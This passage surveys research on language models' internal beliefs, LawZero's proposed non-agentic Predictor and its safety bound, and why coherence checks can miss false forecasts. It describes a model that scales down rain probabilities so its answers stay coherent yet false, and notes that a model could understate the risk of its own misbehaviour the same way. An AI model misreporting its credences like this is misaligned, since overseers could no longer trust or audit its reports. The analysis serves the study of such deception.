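Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that training can produce something like a usable belief. They trained models to recommend flights to a user over five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The model has to infer how much weight the user gives to departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and these weights stay fixed across rounds. One copy of a model was trained on the recommendations of an ideal assistant that updates by Bayes' rule, and another on the flights the user preferred. Training on the ideal assistant's recommendations worked better, even though they are sometimes wrong. This may be because the user's choice in an early round partly depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, whereas the ideal assistant's recommendation depends only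 on the evidence so far.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. For Gemma 2 9B, the copy trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices and about a third for the original model. When the Bayesian copy disagreed, it gave the assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%. When the copy trained on true choices disagreed, it gave them a more even 48% and 26%.

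Probes could also recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, and the Bayesian copy's beliefs were closer to the ideal assistant's. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred beliefs from the Bayesian copy into the other copy, the other copy's recommendations improved, though not to the Bayesian copy's level. They could also shift the Bayesian copy's recommendations by inserting a different starting belief. These interventions are much better evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the model uses the information.

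The models' beliefs were still only partly linked to their outputs. Their token probabilities were more extreme than the ideal assistant's. When the decoded beliefs in a conversation were closer to the ideal ones, the choice probabilities didn't match significantly better. The models never had to write down a probability, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could report their beliefs. Andrews notes that Qiu and colleagues' gains carried over to new tasks. But the method requires an ideal reasoner for the model to copy, and nobody has one for ceasefires or elections.

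### LawZero's Predictor

LawZero wants to build a model that only returns probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that considers many competing theories and favours those that are simple and fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the formal argument, which LawZero announced in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

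The plan starts with a program that would label direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proved results in the training data as facts. It would turn nearly everything else into a record of who said it and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data would record only that the website made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

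Training would then aim at a Bayesian posterior. Let P₀ be the prior, which favours simple explanations, and let D be the labelled data. The target probability of a claim y, given some context x, is

P(y given x) = P₀(y given x and D)

The training objective must be zero when the Predictor gives exactly these probabilities and positive when any of its answers differs. These probabilities all come from a single distribution, so a Predictor that reached zero would be perfectly coherent. Bengio and colleagues don't expect any real Predictor to reach zero.

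A component called the Explainer would propose statements that might explain a claim, and the Predictor would assign them probabilities. If those probabilities implied a different answer from the one the Predictor gives directly, as in the example of the storm and the port closure, the objective would penalise the gap. This is meant to discourage explanations that sound plausible but don't support the conclusion. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must also consider whether the claim is true. This gives the Predictor practice in estimating facts it never observes directly.

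Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers don't depend on the effects they will have. This standard compares the answers with an ideal calculation; faithfulness would instead require them to match the Predictor's own credence. They acknowledge that its hidden layers might contain conclusions it doesn't report. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

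### The safety argument and its assumptions

A predictor that optimizes its score might act to make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly for Brazil. To remove this incentive, the Predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and its training would never reward the effects of its answers. A separate safety filter would withhold any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

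The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount despite the filter:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained Predictors are grouped by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes only a few lines, so the usefulness of this bound depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

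They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, and the Predictor has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A Predictor that underestimated every psychological risk by the same factor could make all 10,000 errors through one bias. They concede in an appendix that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

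The accuracy argument also relies on strong assumptions. The true causes of events must be among the theories the system can express, the data must be informative enough to identify them, and a statement labelled as a fact must have the same meaning for the Predictor as for people. Bengio and colleagues also assume that training makes the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. They use this assumption to prove that confident errors become rare, but achieving the convergence is the difficult part.

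The paper reports no experiments. It describes what the labelling program must do but doesn't provide a finished one, and it leaves tests of the assumptions to future work. Wiblin, introducing an April 2026 interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They also worry that it could arrive too late, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

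The LessWrong discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* raises the more general objection that the model that best fits the data may itself pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning is so general. A commenter replies that developers normally make predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by trapping an existing agent and ordering it to predict. This removes one source of goals, but fitting the data might still create them. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden agent would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or keep making a pattern of errors that training penalizes.

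### Coherent and false

A single bias can also produce a set of probabilities that are coherent but false. Suppose a model has accurate credences about a January day in Montreal but understates the chance of rain in its answers. It can do this by dividing the weights of both possibilities that include rain by four, then rescaling all the weights to sum to one.

| | Credence | Reported |
|---|---|---|
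| Mild and wet | 0.125 | 0.037 |
| Mild and dry | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| Cold and wet | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Cold and dry | 0.675 | 0.794 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| Mild, given rain | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The reported numbers pass every coherence test, because they are what Bayes' rule would give someone who had good evidence of dry weather. The model needs only the number four to keep its answers consistent, however many questions a tester asks, so it doesn't have to invent a false world and keep track of its details. A model could understate the risk of its own misbehaviour in the same way.

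More coherence checks can't expose the false rain forecasts, because those forecasts are coherent. The usual reply is that testers can vary the checks and score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Varied checks do catch cruder methods, such as answering 50% to everything, and a correction learned from one kind of question may fail on another, as ArbitrageForecaster's did.

Outcomes can expose them. If it really rains on 20% of days, reporting 0.059 instead of 0.20 worsens the average Brier score by (0.20 − 0.059)² = 0.02. Luck can hide a difference that small for a while. If q is the false probability and p the true one, the expected difference exceeds two standard errors only after about

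n = 16p(1 − p) / (p − q)²

independent forecasts. That is about 130 days for rain. For a model that reports a 2% risk of a heart attack as 0.2%, it is about 970 patients.

Coherence extends the results of outcome scoring to questions that haven't resolved. If past days have confirmed a model's probabilities for mild weather, for rain on mild days and for rain on cold days, a coherent model can give only one probability for rain overall. LawZero relies on a similar link over time by requiring the Predictor to use the same causal mechanisms for the future as for the past. But such links often still allow a false answer. If outcomes fix the chance of a storm at 0.3 and of a strike at 0.6, a coherent model can still give any probability from 0 to 0.3 that both will happen.

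The available evidence also favours training on outcomes over correcting for coherence. When Chandak and colleagues trained on outcomes, this reduced contradictions even though the training didn't target them. ArbitrageForecaster reduced the contradictions it targeted but didn't improve accuracy. Once developers train on a coherence check, a good score on it is weaker evidence about the rest of the model, so they need to keep some kinds of check out of training.

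Training a model by scoring its forecasts against outcomes can make its stated probabilities more accurate without making them match its credences. Suppose a model's credence in rain is 0.06, and training teaches it to write 0.20 because that number scores better. If training changed only how the model converts credences into written numbers, it may still act as if the chance of rain were 0.06. Its forecasts would be coherent and calibrated, and nobody could discover the mismatch from the forecasts alone.
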